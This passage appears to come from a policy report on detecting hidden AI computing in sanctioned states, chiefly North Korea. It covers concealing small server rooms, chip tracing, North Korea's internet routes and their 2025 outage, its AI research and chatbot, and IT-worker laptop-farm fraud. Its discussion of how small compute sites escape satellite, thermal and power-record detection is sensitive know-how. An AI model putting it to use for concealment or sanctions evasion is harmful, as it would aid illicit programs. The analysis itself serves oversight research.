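*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how sites become harder to detect as they shrink. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW and fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square meters, but it needs large cooling equipment. Cooling towers would make it conspicuous, since only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have one. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel.

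An automated classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10 MW threshold rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

A hundred H100s draw about 100 kW and fit in a 12-meter shipping container. At the serving rates above, that much power could run about 110 agents on H200s or 2,900 on GB300s. The 99 sites Epoch AI tracked in one count averaged nearly 160 MW of IT power, about 1,600 times as much.

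A 100 kW computing room in an ordinary office building would need a few outdoor condensers like those of any air-conditioning system. Its heat would also be hard to pick out, because midday sun delivers up to 1 kW per square meter, so a 2,000-square-meter roof can receive 2 MW, twenty times the room's output. Images taken at night avoid the sunlight but still pick up heat from neighboring air conditioners. Electricity records would show a steady 100 kW load, but many shops with refrigerators have one too, and a foreign government would need access to the power company's records to see it.

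A mine hides the room even better. If its fans moved 200 cubic meters of air a second, 100 kW of heat would warm that air by only about 0.4°C. Seismic or acoustic sensors might pick up the cooling machinery, but somebody would have to place them nearby, and the operator could dampen the vibrations. On a military site, generators, fences and guards attract little notice, and power from the base's own generators doesn't appear in utility records.

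Spending is not much easier to trace. Epoch AI's cost model puts computing hardware at $26 billion per gigawatt, or $2.6 million for 100 kW. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) recommends using financial intelligence to catch secret training projects, but it estimates that illicitly training a model on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B, a large 2024 model, would cost about $441 million.

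Satellite analysis would almost certainly miss the room in all three settings. Outsiders would be more likely to find it through an informant or a supplier's delivery record.

### How much computing could stay hidden

Koopmanschap and Barten use ownership data to estimate a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden AI cluster. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million were in China, and the rest belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of these, leaving on the order of a million chips as the upper limit. They consider a secret site of 100,000 H100-equivalents difficult to conceal but cannot rule one out. Their analysis excludes gaming cards.

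The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the United States and China could locate 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The remaining 1.5% would be about 225,000 H100-equivalents, based on the early-2026 stock. The estimate depends on both governments cooperating and on investigators being able to use customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Those records might end with a trader in a third country for chips that reached Russia or Iran through resellers.

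MIRI, a research institute that favors halting frontier AI development, is more optimistic still. Its paper *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that a secret training operation spread over many sites would be very unlikely to stay hidden if detection methods were combined. That conclusion concerns training under an international agreement, so it offers little reassurance about one room of computers running a downloaded model in a state that admits no inspectors.

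### Confidence in each country

The table gives a rough judgment of how much confidence each method supports.

| Method | North Korea | Iran | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGP and traceroutes, for public foreign routes | High | High | High for major routes, moderate for the full list |
| Address scans, for locating AI hardware | Very low | Low | Low |
| Satellite images, for sites above 10 MW | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
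| Satellite images, for one server room | Very low | Very low | Very low |
| Trade records, for chip totals | Low | Low | Low to moderate |
| Papers, broadcasts and leaks, for the existence of hardware | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate to high |

The three countries have the same satellite rating for different reasons. North Korea has few industries that would need a new 10 MW cooling plant, so one should stand out unless it is built underground. In Iran, clear desert skies make imaging easier, but operators in hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates sometimes put substations indoors, which hides one of the three identifying features. Russia has far more industrial sites that resemble data centers, but its commercial operators need to advertise their capacity to find customers, so analysts often have an address to start from.

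## North Korea's two internet links

Every public route into North Korea ends at one company, Star Joint Venture, which runs the country's only autonomous system, AS131279. In April 2026 CAIDA, a research center in San Diego that maps how networks connect, listed the system with 1,024 addresses in four blocks. Many American universities have more than sixty times as many. CAIDA also listed two transit providers and no customers for the system.

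An IPv4 address is 32 bits long. Engineers write a block of addresses as its first address, a slash, and the number of leading bits that all the addresses share. Star holds 175.45.176.0/22, so 22 bits are fixed and 10 are free, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 addresses. It announces them to other networks as four /24 blocks of 256 addresses each. The third number in an address (176, 177, 178 or 179) shows which block it belongs to.

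Hundreds of devices can share one address, so the small number of addresses does not limit the number of users or the capacity of the links. It does make North Korean traffic easy to recognize and block, so North Koreans also use addresses registered in other countries.

### From one carrier to two

From 2010 Star bought its transit from China Unicom, a large state carrier. The satellite operator Intelsat carried part of the traffic for about a year in 2012 and 2013, and then China Unicom was the only carrier again. North Korea Tech's *North Korea gets a new Internet link from Russia* calls this reliance on one carrier a single point of failure that could take the whole country offline.

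TransTelekom, a subsidiary of Russia's railway operator, became North Korea's second carrier on 1 October 2017. Analysts at the monitoring company Dyn saw the change in BGP routing data almost immediately. Routers on other continents soon had a path to North Korea ending in "20485, 131279", where 20485 is TransTelekom's network number. Dyn's graph, in 38 North's *Russia Provides New Internet Connection to North Korea*, shows a short period of instability followed by steady service through both carriers. TransTelekom commented only after the article appeared and did not dispute the new link.

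US Cyber Command had reportedly just ended a campaign against North Korean military hackers, and Beijing was pressing Chinese companies to stop doing business with the North. North Korea Tech saw the link as a reaction to both. TransTelekom had registered an address block called KPOST-NET2 in the Russian city of Khabarovsk on 12 September, according to Trend Micro's *Russian Infrastructure Plays Crucial Role in North Korean Cybercrime Operations*. If the block belonged to the same project, preparations began at least 19 days before the route appeared.

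The cable presumably crosses the Tumen River on the Friendship Bridge, a railway bridge between Khasan in Russia and Tumangang in North Korea. TransTelekom lays its fiber along railways, and its map shows a line to the border. BGP data cannot confirm the crossing or show the number of cables or their capacity. The routing tables would also look the same if the Chinese and Russian links shared a duct on the way into Pyongyang, where digging in one place could cut both.

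### How traffic divides between China and Russia

A network's BGP announcements steer its incoming traffic. Star chooses which carrier takes its outgoing packets, so a request from Pyongyang can leave through Russia and the answer can return through China. Routing tables therefore show only how incoming traffic is split between the carriers. They show the split by address block, and different blocks may carry very different amounts of traffic.

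That may explain why the early figures look inconsistent. Analysts estimated that the Russian link carried about 60% of the country's traffic in October 2017, according to Business Insider's *A state-sponsored Russian company is providing internet for North Korea*, which cited Reuters. But Recorded Future's *Shifting Patterns in Internet Use* (2018) found that between March and August 2018, TransTelekom carried only the 178 block and China Unicom carried the other three. Both could be right if the busiest machines were in the 178 block. Star may also have moved blocks between carriers in the meantime.

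By March 2025, the rest of the internet reached North Korea's 176 block only through China and its 177 block only through Russia. *North Korea Downed by Faulty ROA*, by Madory, traced these routes for the monitoring company Kentik while investigating a failure that month. This is the latest direct evidence, and it does not cover the other two blocks.

Indirect evidence from April 2026 fits the same pattern. The data company IPinfo sends pings, short test messages, from machines called probes in many cities and times the replies. IPinfo's *North Korea* pairs an address in the 177 block with a probe in Khabarovsk (82 milliseconds) and one in the 176 block with a probe in Hong Kong (64 milliseconds).

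A probe in Guangzhou, in southern China, received a reply from an address in the 178 block in 7.45 milliseconds. Even over a perfectly straight fiber, the machine that replied could be at most 745 km away, and Pyongyang is over 2,000 km from Guangzhou. So at least one "North Korean" address almost certainly belongs to a machine in or near southern China, perhaps a router at the far end of Star's link.

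North Korea's public websites depend mostly on China. IPinfo's list of the country's main web hosts has 13 addresses in the 176 block, including those of the state news agency KCNA, the party newspaper Rodong Sinmun and the airline Air Koryo. Only four are in the 177 block, including one used by Kim Chaek University of Technology. Each carrier's share of traffic in 2026 is unknown.

The Chinese link also has a middleman, Cenbong International Holdings of Hong Kong, which takes the 176 route from Star and passes it to China Unicom. In December 2025 IPinfo's *AS134544* listed Star as Cenbong's only customer and listed no websites on Cenbong's own 1,792 addresses. It also listed a second provider for Cenbong, HKBN Enterprise Solutions of Hong Kong. Madory saw the 176 route leave only through China Unicom, so the HKBN connection may be a backup or may serve only Cenbong's own addresses.

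### New bridges and borrowed addresses

Russia and North Korea opened a road bridge across their border in September 2026. The two countries plan 14 bus trips a day over it between Vladivostok and the North Korean city of Rason, according to Sokolin (2026), in *Russia, North Korea to operate 14 trips daily on bus route*, and experts expect the buses to carry more North Korean workers than Russian tourists. A month later, North Korea and China opened the New Yalu River Bridge, which had stood unused for over a decade. Lankov (2026), in *Why a road link to Russia is North Korea's newest "bridge to nowhere"*, suggests that this nickname now fits the Russian bridge better than the Chinese one.

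A bridge is a convenient place to lay a cable, but there is no public sign of a new carrier. CAIDA counted two providers in April 2026, and that summer Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* still said North Korea had four routes. Both observations were made before the bridges opened. A new cable run by TransTelekom or China Unicom would not show up in this kind of data, because the path of network numbers would stay the same.

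The clearer sign of growth is a set of internet addresses on the Russian side of the border. Trend Micro studied hackers working in North Korea's interest who usually hid behind a commercial VPN (a service that makes traffic appear to come from elsewhere). Sometimes they apparently forgot to switch it on, which exposed addresses belonging to TransTelekom. The company had registered most of them in Khasan, a small town a mile from North Korea.

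| Block | Registered holder | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| 175.45.176.0/22 | Star Joint Venture | North Korea's official range |
| 210.52.109.0/24 | China Netcom, under the name KPTC | In use in 2018; KPTC is North Korea's state telecom company |
| 77.94.35.0/24 | A Russian satellite company | In use in 2018, when it led to a firm in Lebanon |
| 188.43.136.0/24 | TransTelekom, Khabarovsk | Created September 2017 |
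| 83.234.227.0/24 | TransTelekom, Khasan | Created June 2023 |
| 80.237.84.0/24 | TransTelekom, Khasan | Created September 2024 |
| 80.237.87.0/24 | TransTelekom, Khasan | Created December 2024 |

The second and third rows come from Recorded Future, and the Russian blocks come from Trend Micro, which also flagged five individual TransTelekom addresses. The four Russian blocks hold a total of 1,024 addresses, as many as Star's official range. A foreign company that filters out all of Star's addresses would still accept traffic from the Russian blocks.

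The town where an address is registered may not be where its user is. Someone in Pyongyang could use a Khasan address over the border cable, and Trend Micro could not establish the location of someone who had used one of the five single addresses. It has only low to medium confidence that North Korean and Russian organizations are sharing infrastructure deliberately. It also concludes, with low confidence, that North Korean IT workers in China, Russia, Pakistan and elsewhere report home through two addresses in the Khabarovsk block and two in Star's own range.

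### The routing failure of 18 March 2025

BGP does not check who may announce a block of addresses, so network operators have added a check. The holder of a block can publish a Route Origin Authorization (ROA), a signed record that names the autonomous system allowed to announce it. The record can also set a maximum prefix length, which limits how small a slice of the block anyone may announce separately. This limit guards against hijackers, because routers use the most specific route they have, and a hijacker who announced a small slice would otherwise receive its traffic. Carriers that run the check reject routes that contradict an authorization and accept all others, including routes that have no authorization.

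North Korea's routes had no signed authorization until 18 March 2025, so they passed validation checks. At 09:30:15 UTC that day, APNIC, the address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, signed the country's first authorization to protect them, with a maximum prefix length of 22. All four of Star's routes were /24s, which exceeded that limit, so they now conflicted with the authorization.

Large carriers began dropping the routes about six minutes later. Madory tracked this through RouteViews, a public BGP archive. Arelion of Sweden dropped the 176 route first, and almost a hundred of the archive's sources lost it as a result. GTT and Verizon followed. Many sources then briefly reached the route through Cogent, until Cogent dropped it too. The number of sources that still had the route settled at around 100. They included networks behind three carriers that never rejected it: Telecom Italia's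 Sparkle, Hurricane Electric and Orange. On the Russian side, PCCW and Zayo dropped the 177 route early, and Cogent dropped it last.

The outage was partial, although Kentik later called it a national outage. Kentik has found that routes that fail the check rarely reach more than a third of the internet, so most foreign networks probably lost their connection to North Korea while a sizable minority kept it. China Unicom kept passing the 176 route to other networks. People in Pyongyang who mainly used Chinese websites may have noticed little, but anyone contacting a server whose carriers had dropped the route would have received no reply.

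The repair was simple but took more than 16 hours. North Korea published additional authorizations that matched its /24s, and its routes became valid for the first time. Leaving out the optional maximum length would also have worked. Madory does not know whether the error was deliberate, but an accident is more likely because setting the maximum length too short is the most common mistake in these records.

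The second carrier did not help, because the faulty record covered the routes through both. But Star's authorization did not apply to the Russian-registered blocks, which TransTelekom announces itself. A second carrier also does not help when the fault is inside North Korea. López and Alfaro, in *North Korea Lost Internet Access This Weekend*, describe an outage of several hours that experts thought had begun inside the country.

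### Who is online, and who is on Kwangmyong

Few North Koreans can use these links. According to 38 North, the places with access in 2017 were major universities, government departments, large companies and the military's cyber units. It added that foreigners could connect by smartphone and that elite families probably could too. Companies use the links to email foreign partners and arrange deals, and scientists use them to download papers.

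Recorded Future describes a narrower group of users, the senior leadership and their families, and repeats journalists' estimates as low as "a few dozen families". It worked from traffic data, which show what an address did and when but don't identify the user. Activity was highest between about 8 in the morning and 8 or 9 in the evening. In 2017 the busiest days were Saturday and Sunday, with a lot of gaming and video. In 2018 weekday use rose and weekend use fell, and Recorded Future concluded that the internet was becoming a tool for work. The change fits students, officials and company staff at least as well as the ruling families, so 38 North's broader list seems more plausible.

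Other North Koreans with a network connection use Kwangmyong, the domestic intranet. It has websites and browsers, but its users cannot open foreign sites. Star does not announce Kwangmyong to other networks, so foreigners cannot reach or measure it, and Recorded Future's data do not cover it.

It is unclear how strictly the operators separate the two networks. If the networks share no equipment, an intruder from abroad would need someone to carry software from one to the other by hand, but if they meet in the same building, one badly configured machine could connect them. North Korea finished the exterior of a new Internet Communication Bureau in Pyongyang in August 2018, and North Korea Tech suggested that the building might house the country's public web servers or a gateway for monitoring all foreign traffic.

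If North Korea wanted to run an AI model for its officials or weapons designers, Kwangmyong would be the natural place to host it. Users across the country could reach the model without the server having a public internet address.

### What China and Russia could do

If China Unicom stopped carrying Star's routes, the 176 block would disappear from most of the internet, along with KCNA and most other official sites. The servers that translate .kp names into numerical addresses would disappear too. Aben pointed out in 2015 that both working servers were in that block, and IPinfo still lists name servers at the same two addresses. Foreigners would then struggle to find even the sites that Russia carries, unless they already knew the numerical addresses.

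Star could undo much of this quickly by announcing the 176 block to TransTelekom instead. The new route would spread within minutes, and the authorizations published in 2025 would not prevent this, because they specify who may originate a route, not who may carry it. It is unknown whether the Russian cable could handle all the traffic. China could likewise take over if Russia withdrew, so Beijing and Moscow would have to act together to take Star off the internet completely. But TransTelekom could also cancel the Khasan and Khabarovsk blocks, which might affect North Korea's hackers more than losing the official route.

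Either carrier could instead filter the traffic by slowing the link, blocking chosen destinations or refusing connections to known VPN services. But a user who connects through a rented server in a third country reveals only that server's address.

China seems to have used this power sparingly. Recorded Future found that North Korea's elite used Facebook, Google and Instagram until late 2017, mostly without hiding their activity. China Unicom was Star's only carrier for most of that period, and the Chinese government blocked all three services for its own population.

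Russia would probably be unwilling to apply pressure while it depends on North Korean help in its war against Ukraine. In late November 2026, Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that Pyongyang had temporarily halted some military support over a diplomatic dispute. The Kremlin would not comment on the reports and described relations as neighborly (Bremer, 2026, *Russia says North Korea relations remain 'neighborly' after reports of dispute*). Ukraine has an interest in spreading such a story. If the story is true, North Korea can also put pressure on Russia, and Moscow would risk losing more military support by interfering with the cable.

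The 2025 failure suggests that Star's routes could be disrupted from outside both countries. Many carriers automatically follow the records that APNIC signs, so a false record could make much of the internet drop those routes within minutes. A false record would not affect the Russian-registered blocks, and using the registry to attack a network would give every other government a reason to stop trusting it.

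Kwangmyong, the mobile network and any AI model on a domestic server would keep running during a complete cutoff. Agents with targets abroad would need another connection, but they send so little data that a satellite terminal or a phone within range of a Chinese mast across the Yalu River could carry it. North Koreans working abroad already use local connections and would lose little except their usual contact with home. Foreign researchers who rely on North Korean state media websites would lose access to them.

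## Computing inside North Korea

The AI hardware analysts have identified in North Korea is mainly old gaming cards, and they know of no large data center there. Most of this evidence comes from North Korean journal papers that name the processor the researchers used. A chatbot shown on state television in November 2026 adds some evidence about software but very little about hardware.

### Processors named in research papers

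The Institute for National Security Strategy (INSS), a think tank tied to South Korea's intelligence service, has published two studies of North Korean AI research. The Shib Daily's *North Korea Uses Banned Nvidia GPUs to Supercharge Crypto Theft Efforts* reports that the first, *Analysis of North Korea's AI Status and Policy Considerations*, came out on 30 November 2025. The study covered recent work on facial recognition, tracking several moving objects at once, lightweight voice synthesis and identifying accents. Particle.news' *South Korean Report* reports that the North Korean researchers were trying to improve accuracy and speed with limited computing. INSS warned that the results could help North Korea make deepfakes and steal cryptocurrency on a larger scale.

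The work came from the Academy of Sciences' Mathematics Research Institute and a university that the English-language press calls "Pyongyang Lee University". The name is probably a mistranslation, because the Korean for "science university" begins with a syllable that is also the surname Lee.

Press reports also say that the researchers used an Nvidia "GeForce RTX 2700", a card that Nvidia never sold. Someone most likely swapped two digits of the RTX 2070, a gaming card with 8 GB of memory. Particle.news attributes the number to the INSS report, while MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that reposts news, attributes it to the South Korean newspaper Chosun Daily. It is unclear whether the newspaper, INSS or the North Korean researchers made the mistake.

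The RTX 2070 went on sale in October 2018, ten months after the UN banned all sales of computers and electronics to North Korea. If the researchers had one in the country, someone must have brought it in despite the ban.

INSS published its second study in June 2026, after analyzing recent publications from North Korean universities. According to the Human Rights Foundation's newsletter, the study found that most of the hardware dated from 2016–2018 or consisted of smuggled secondhand chips. INSS concluded that North Korea probably had working facial recognition, speech synthesis, voice analysis and visual tracking.

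Laboratories at Kim Il Sung University were using Nvidia's GTX 980, a 2014 gaming card with 4 GB of memory, according to an older Daily NK article, *North Korea releases details about development real time license plate recognition technology*. Other researchers apparently ran deep learning on ordinary processors because they lacked good graphics cards. The article describes Nvidia's 3000-series cards as current, so it probably dates from between 2020 and 2022.

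These papers are better evidence of what ordinary university researchers use than of the best hardware in the country, because a military laboratory with smuggled accelerators would have no reason to mention them in a journal. Some of the cards may also have been outside North Korea, since North Korean scientists have worked with colleagues in China.

### What the researchers build

38 North's *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) traces the country's AI research back at least to Eunbyul, a 1998 program that plays the board game Go. *North Korea's National Cyber–AI Strategy under Kim Jong-un* (Yoon, 2025) reports that in March 2025 Kim named drones and AI as the most important areas of defense research to develop. The government planned to raise science spending by 9.0% that year, compared with 3.8% for the whole budget. It publishes only growth rates, and the science figure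 includes the space program, so outsiders can't work out how much goes to AI.

Yoon also listed 19 papers on AI and networking from the first 2025 issues of three North Korean journals. Some describe programs that correct the color of underwater photographs, forecast fine dust, recognize Korean speech and find the coronary arteries in heart scans. The papers are a page or two long, which makes their quality hard to judge. But they use familiar methods from abroad, such as YOLO, which finds objects in images, and U-Net, which outlines them.

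Models like these need little hardware. The original U-Net has about 31 million parameters. Training typically takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter, for the weights and the running totals used to adjust them:

31 million × 16 bytes ≈ 0.5 GB

The images and intermediate results take up a few more gigabytes, and the total still fits in the memory of an RTX 2070. At the same 16 bytes per parameter, a language model with a trillion parameters would need 16 TB.

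One of the 19 papers describes a question-answering system built on a bidirectional LSTM, a neural network that reads a sentence word by word in both directions. Most developers elsewhere had switched years earlier to transformers, the design behind ChatGPT. The journals therefore contain little evidence that North Korean universities were close to training their own large language model at the start of 2025.

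Some researchers were studying them, though. In February 2025 state media introduced Kim Il Sung University's Artificial Intelligence Technology Research Institute and showed a document there titled "GPT-4 Example: Essay Writing", according to The Asia Business Daily's *"DeepSeek Success Is a Defeat for the US," Says North Korea*. The institute helped build the chatbot that appeared the next year.

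### The Fountain of Wisdom

The institute and Phurunhanul Trading Co, a Pyongyang software developer, showed "AI Service System 1.0, Fountain of Wisdom" at a national IT exhibition from 19 to 30 October 2026. Ryongnamsan TV, a state channel, broadcast a report on it on 17 November. 38 North analyzed the footage in *North Korea Shows Off an AI Chatbot* and concluded that the system was apparently the country's first AI chatbot. The chatbot answers science and technology questions in Korean or English and translates text, according to a Reuters report on the analysis, *North Korea shows off AI chatbot at IT exhibition* (Dunya News, 2026).

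The screen of North Korea's AI chatbot looks much like ChatGPT's, apart from a warning. *North Korea Deploys Its Own AI Chatbot* (Dupré, 2026) quotes 38 North's translation of the warning, which begins, "Only questions related to science and technology may be asked." The warning also forbids political and "uncultured" questions and makes users responsible for any malicious use.

The footage suggests that the developers supplement the warning with a classifier, a program that sorts each question into a category before the main model receives it. The classifier could let questions about chemistry through and block questions about the leadership. Such a filter suits a borrowed model because the developers cannot easily find and remove everything the model learned about North Korea from a foreign company's training data. Blocking questions is also much cheaper than retraining the model.

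38 North thinks the main model is more likely to be an American or Chinese open-weight model, such as Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen, than one developed entirely in North Korea. The amount of computing involved makes that plausible. Suppose the model has 30 billion parameters. By the usual rule of thumb, training it from scratch on 10 trillion tokens would take:

6 × 30 billion × 10 trillion = 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

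That is about 510 H100s running for 100 days. The developers could instead download a finished model and fine-tune it, meaning train it a little further on their own material. Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens of Korean technical text would take 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about 12 hours on a single H100. They might not have trained the main model at all, since Gemma and Qwen already handle Korean.

The developers did not disclose the hardware. At 4 bits per parameter, a 30-billion-parameter model needs about 18 GB including working memory, so three 8 GB gaming cards could hold it. A smaller version could run on a laptop at the exhibition.

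Even a national service might not need a data center. If 10,000 people each asked ten questions a day and got 500-token answers, the system would generate 50 million tokens a day, or about 580 a second on average. One server with eight H100s could probably handle that load. The domestic network could easily carry the text. According to a South Korean government study that Yoon cites, the fiber to provincial capitals has a capacity of at least "3GB", presumably 3 gigabits a second.

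The chatbot shows that a North Korean team can adapt a language model, build an interface and filter questions, but it is not evidence that the country can train such a model or owns any data-center accelerators.

### Help from China and Russia

In November 2016 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2321, which bans scientific and technical cooperation with North Korea, with limited exceptions. 38 North's *North Korea's International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) examined whether North Korean AI researchers were still working with foreigners, and Daum's *Despite ban, North Korea's global AI collaborations grow* reported that they were. Yoon gives the example of Ri Jong Hyok, a North Korean scientist who published papers with Chinese colleagues until recently and set up a joint venture with a Chinese company.

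Such a partnership could provide help that customs inspections would not detect. A co-author in China could run an experiment on a university's accelerators and send back the trained weights, or explain how to get a model working on old cards. But Beijing has been cautious about official cooperation, which Yoon attributes to international opinion about North Korea's nuclear weapons. Yoon notes that the two governments held few events for the 75th anniversary of their relations in 2024.

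Russia has been more willing to put cooperation in writing. Article 10 of the treaty that Kim and Vladimir Putin signed in June 2024 encourages joint research in AI and information technology. That October, the two countries' digital ministries signed an agreement during a joint IT exhibition in North Korea. The state newspaper listed presentations on subjects including mobile communications, information security and industrial software.

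None of this is a delivery of AI chips. Russia has trouble buying them for itself, so it may have more to offer in training and software. Yoon raises the possibility that Chinese or Indian technology could reach North Korea through Russia's network of partners.

### Electricity and data centers

Yoon counts chronic power shortages among the main limits on North Korea's AI plans, along with poor hardware and the lack of data on a closed network. How much the shortages matter depends heavily on the scale of the computing.

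A small diesel generator could run one server with eight H100s on around 3 liters of fuel an hour. A 1 MW site would burn roughly 260 liters an hour, or 2.3 million liters a year. That is about 3% of the 500,000 barrels of refined oil products that the UN allows North Korea to import annually. The government could spare that much fuel for a military project, or it could give the site priority on the grid. Power cuts would interrupt the agents' work, but the operators could restart the model from disk.

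Repeating the Grok 4 training run would take 180 MW, the output of a mid-sized power station. The government would have to take that electricity from factories and homes for months.

38 North's chatbot analysis says the lack of large data centers could hamper deployment of the most advanced models. North Korea certainly has some server rooms, since its intranet has websites and online shops, and cloud services were a popular theme at its 2021 IT exhibition. One of these rooms may contain a few accelerators.

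### How tightly the sanctions bind

The evidence supports two views of what the chip shortage means. One is that sanctions are working. University researchers depend on cards at least eight years old, their published methods lag behind those used abroad, and their best-known chatbot probably runs on a foreign model. A country in this position cannot train a frontier model and would struggle to run many copies of one.

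The other view is that the regime does not need frontier models for much of what it wants to do. North Korea already uses facial recognition and is building a database of citizens' photographs and fingerprints, according to the Stimson Center's *Digital Surveillance in North Korea*. The regime is also adding cameras along the northern border and on roads outside Pyongyang.

Searching such a database takes little computing power and is easier than collecting the photographs and installing the cameras. A small neural network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, typically 512, so that two pictures of the same person get similar lists. At 4 bytes per number, the lists for all 26 million North Koreans take up about 53 GB, which fits in the memory of an ordinary server. Comparing a new photograph with every one of them takes about a second without an accelerator.

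Hackers also benefit from AI tools that need little computing. South Korean intelligence has seen signs that North Koreans use generative AI to find hacking targets, according to NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI*. 38 North's *North Korea's Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026) urges companies to prepare for synthetic media and AI-assisted deception. Faking a voice or writing a convincing email takes far less computing than running a thousand agents to break into networks. North Koreans can also use foreign services for such work. An expert told a conference that universities in the country use ChatGPT, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *North using generative AI to train hackers, conduct research, experts say*.

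The argument that small models are enough for surveillance and fraud is convincing. Sanctions matter much more for running many capable AI agents inside North Korea, as the table shows.

| Level of hosting | Hardware needed | Visible evidence in North Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Store the weights | A disk | Well within reach |
| Run a few copies of a small model | One to three gaming cards | Very likely happening already |
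| Run a few copies of a leading open model | One to three servers with eight 80 GB chips each | Possible, but no direct evidence |
| Run 4,000 agents | About 2,900 H200s or 70 GB300s | No sign |
| Train a frontier model | 145,000 H100s or more | Practically ruled out |

### What a small purchase could add

The cheapest upgrade would be a pair of Mac Studio desktops like those that ran Kimi K2 Thinking. One person could carry them across a border in luggage, and they would give a weapons designer or a hacking team a capable but slow AI assistant.

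A server with eight H200s would hold most of the leading open models. At the rate Artificial Analysis measured, it could run about 11 agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro. It would cost about $260,000 according to Epoch AI's cost model, plus a smuggler's markup.

One rack of 72 GB300s would make a much bigger difference. It could run about 4,100 agents on 140 kW and would cost roughly $3.6 million under the same cost model. North Korean hackers have stolen far more than that in single thefts, so the country could afford one. But the rack would be hard to buy unnoticed, and it weighs more than a tonne and needs liquid cooling. Its operators would also have to install it without Nvidia's help and smuggle in replacement parts.

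## North Korean IT workers, laptop farms and foreign cloud services

A country with few AI accelerators can still use computers in other countries. North Koreans do this on a large scale by taking remote programming jobs at foreign companies under false names and working through laptops in American homes. The jobs give them logins to company networks and earn the government hundreds of millions of dollars a year. North Korea could also rent AI chips from cloud providers, but there is much less evidence that it does.

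### The job fraud

North Korean government bodies send programmers abroad in teams, mostly to China and Russia. The programmers apply for remote jobs, many of them at American companies, using stolen, borrowed or invented identities. When a company hires one, it sends a laptop to the address of a paid helper in the United States. The helper keeps the laptop online so that the worker can control it from abroad while appearing to work from home. Investigators call a house with several such laptops a laptop farm. The wages go to accounts controlled by helpers or other launderers, who pass the money on.

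Microsoft has also observed IT workers operating from inside North Korea. Bank accounts and phone numbers are hard to get there, so these workers need helpers even to sign up for the platforms where companies advertise jobs.

The fraud has become harder to trace. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) describes workers who win a job and then pay a freelancer in Pakistan, India or Nigeria a fraction of the salary to do the work, so the employer may never deal directly with a North Korean. The FBI also found that workers almost always copy company data, because most of them have to record their screens to show their supervisors their daily work. Some have threatened former employers with leaks or violence to get more money.

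### How many workers and how much money

The main official estimates come from the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a group of 11 governments that includes the United States, Japan and South Korea. The MSMT's *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) covers January 2024 to September 2025 and estimates that 1,000 to 1,500 IT workers were in China, the overwhelming majority of the total. Smaller teams worked in Russia, Laos, Cambodia and four African countries. IBTimes UK's *North Korea Accused of Stealing $2.84 Billion in Crypto Since 2024* reports the MSMT's estimate of 1,000 to 2,000 workers abroad, who brought in $350 million to $800 million in 2024.

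Those figures imply an income of between $175,000 and $800,000 per worker, which is more than most programming jobs pay. However, workers can hold several jobs at once, and the count excludes workers inside North Korea. The FBI refers to "thousands" of workers, which would make the income per worker more believable. CSIS's *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker* gives the same income range, but probably repeats the estimate rather than confirming it.

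Estimates also differ on how much of the money the government receives. IBTimes UK reports that about half goes back to Pyongyang, whereas the FBI estimates the government's share at 85–90%. Combining the lowest and highest estimates of total earnings and the government's share, the government would have received between $175 million and $720 million in 2024.

MSMT's newest study, *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), covers North Korean laborers of all kinds. It estimates that 35,600 to 101,280 of them work abroad and together earn up to $800 million a year, according to Jung's *N. Korea's overseas workers generate up to $800m a year* (2026). The earlier estimate for IT workers alone had the same maximum, so if the new total includes IT work, the top of the earlier range is almost certainly too high.

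### Christina Chapman's laptop farm

Christina Chapman ran one of the largest known laptop farms from her home in Litchfield Park, Arizona. The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) reports that the workers she helped used 68 stolen identities and deceived 309 American companies and two foreign ones. The companies included an aerospace manufacturer, a carmaker and a Silicon Valley technology company. The workers also tried to get jobs at two US government agencies, mostly without success.

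Agents searched the house in October 2023 and seized more than 90 laptops. Chapman had attached notes identifying the company and false identity associated with each one. She had also shipped 49 laptops and other devices abroad, several of them to a Chinese city on the North Korean border.

The scheme brought in more than $17 million, or about $55,000 per company, which suggests that many of the jobs were short. Chapman charged the workers $176,850, about 1% of the total, according to Fortune (2025). A judge ordered her to pay that amount and to forfeit another $284,556 that was due to go to the North Koreans, which together came to less than 3% of what the scheme earned. In July 2025 the judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison.

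The ninety office laptops in the Chapman case add almost nothing to North Korea's AI capacity, but each one came with a login to a company's network. IBTimes UK reports that the workers' projects often involve AI. A worker on such a project might be able to use the employer's accelerators or copy its models' weights. The official account of the case does not mention either happening.

It is also unclear how often the workers pass their access to North Korea's hackers. The monitors acknowledge that the two groups sometimes work together, but 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) criticizes them for not explaining whether this cooperation is systematic.

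### The charges and raids of October 2026

On 13 October 2026 the US government announced two arrests, charges against 14 people and the seizure of about 187 devices, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Coordinated Actions to Combat North Korean Remote IT Worker* (2026). The announcement covered an indictment in Ohio and a series of raids in Texas.

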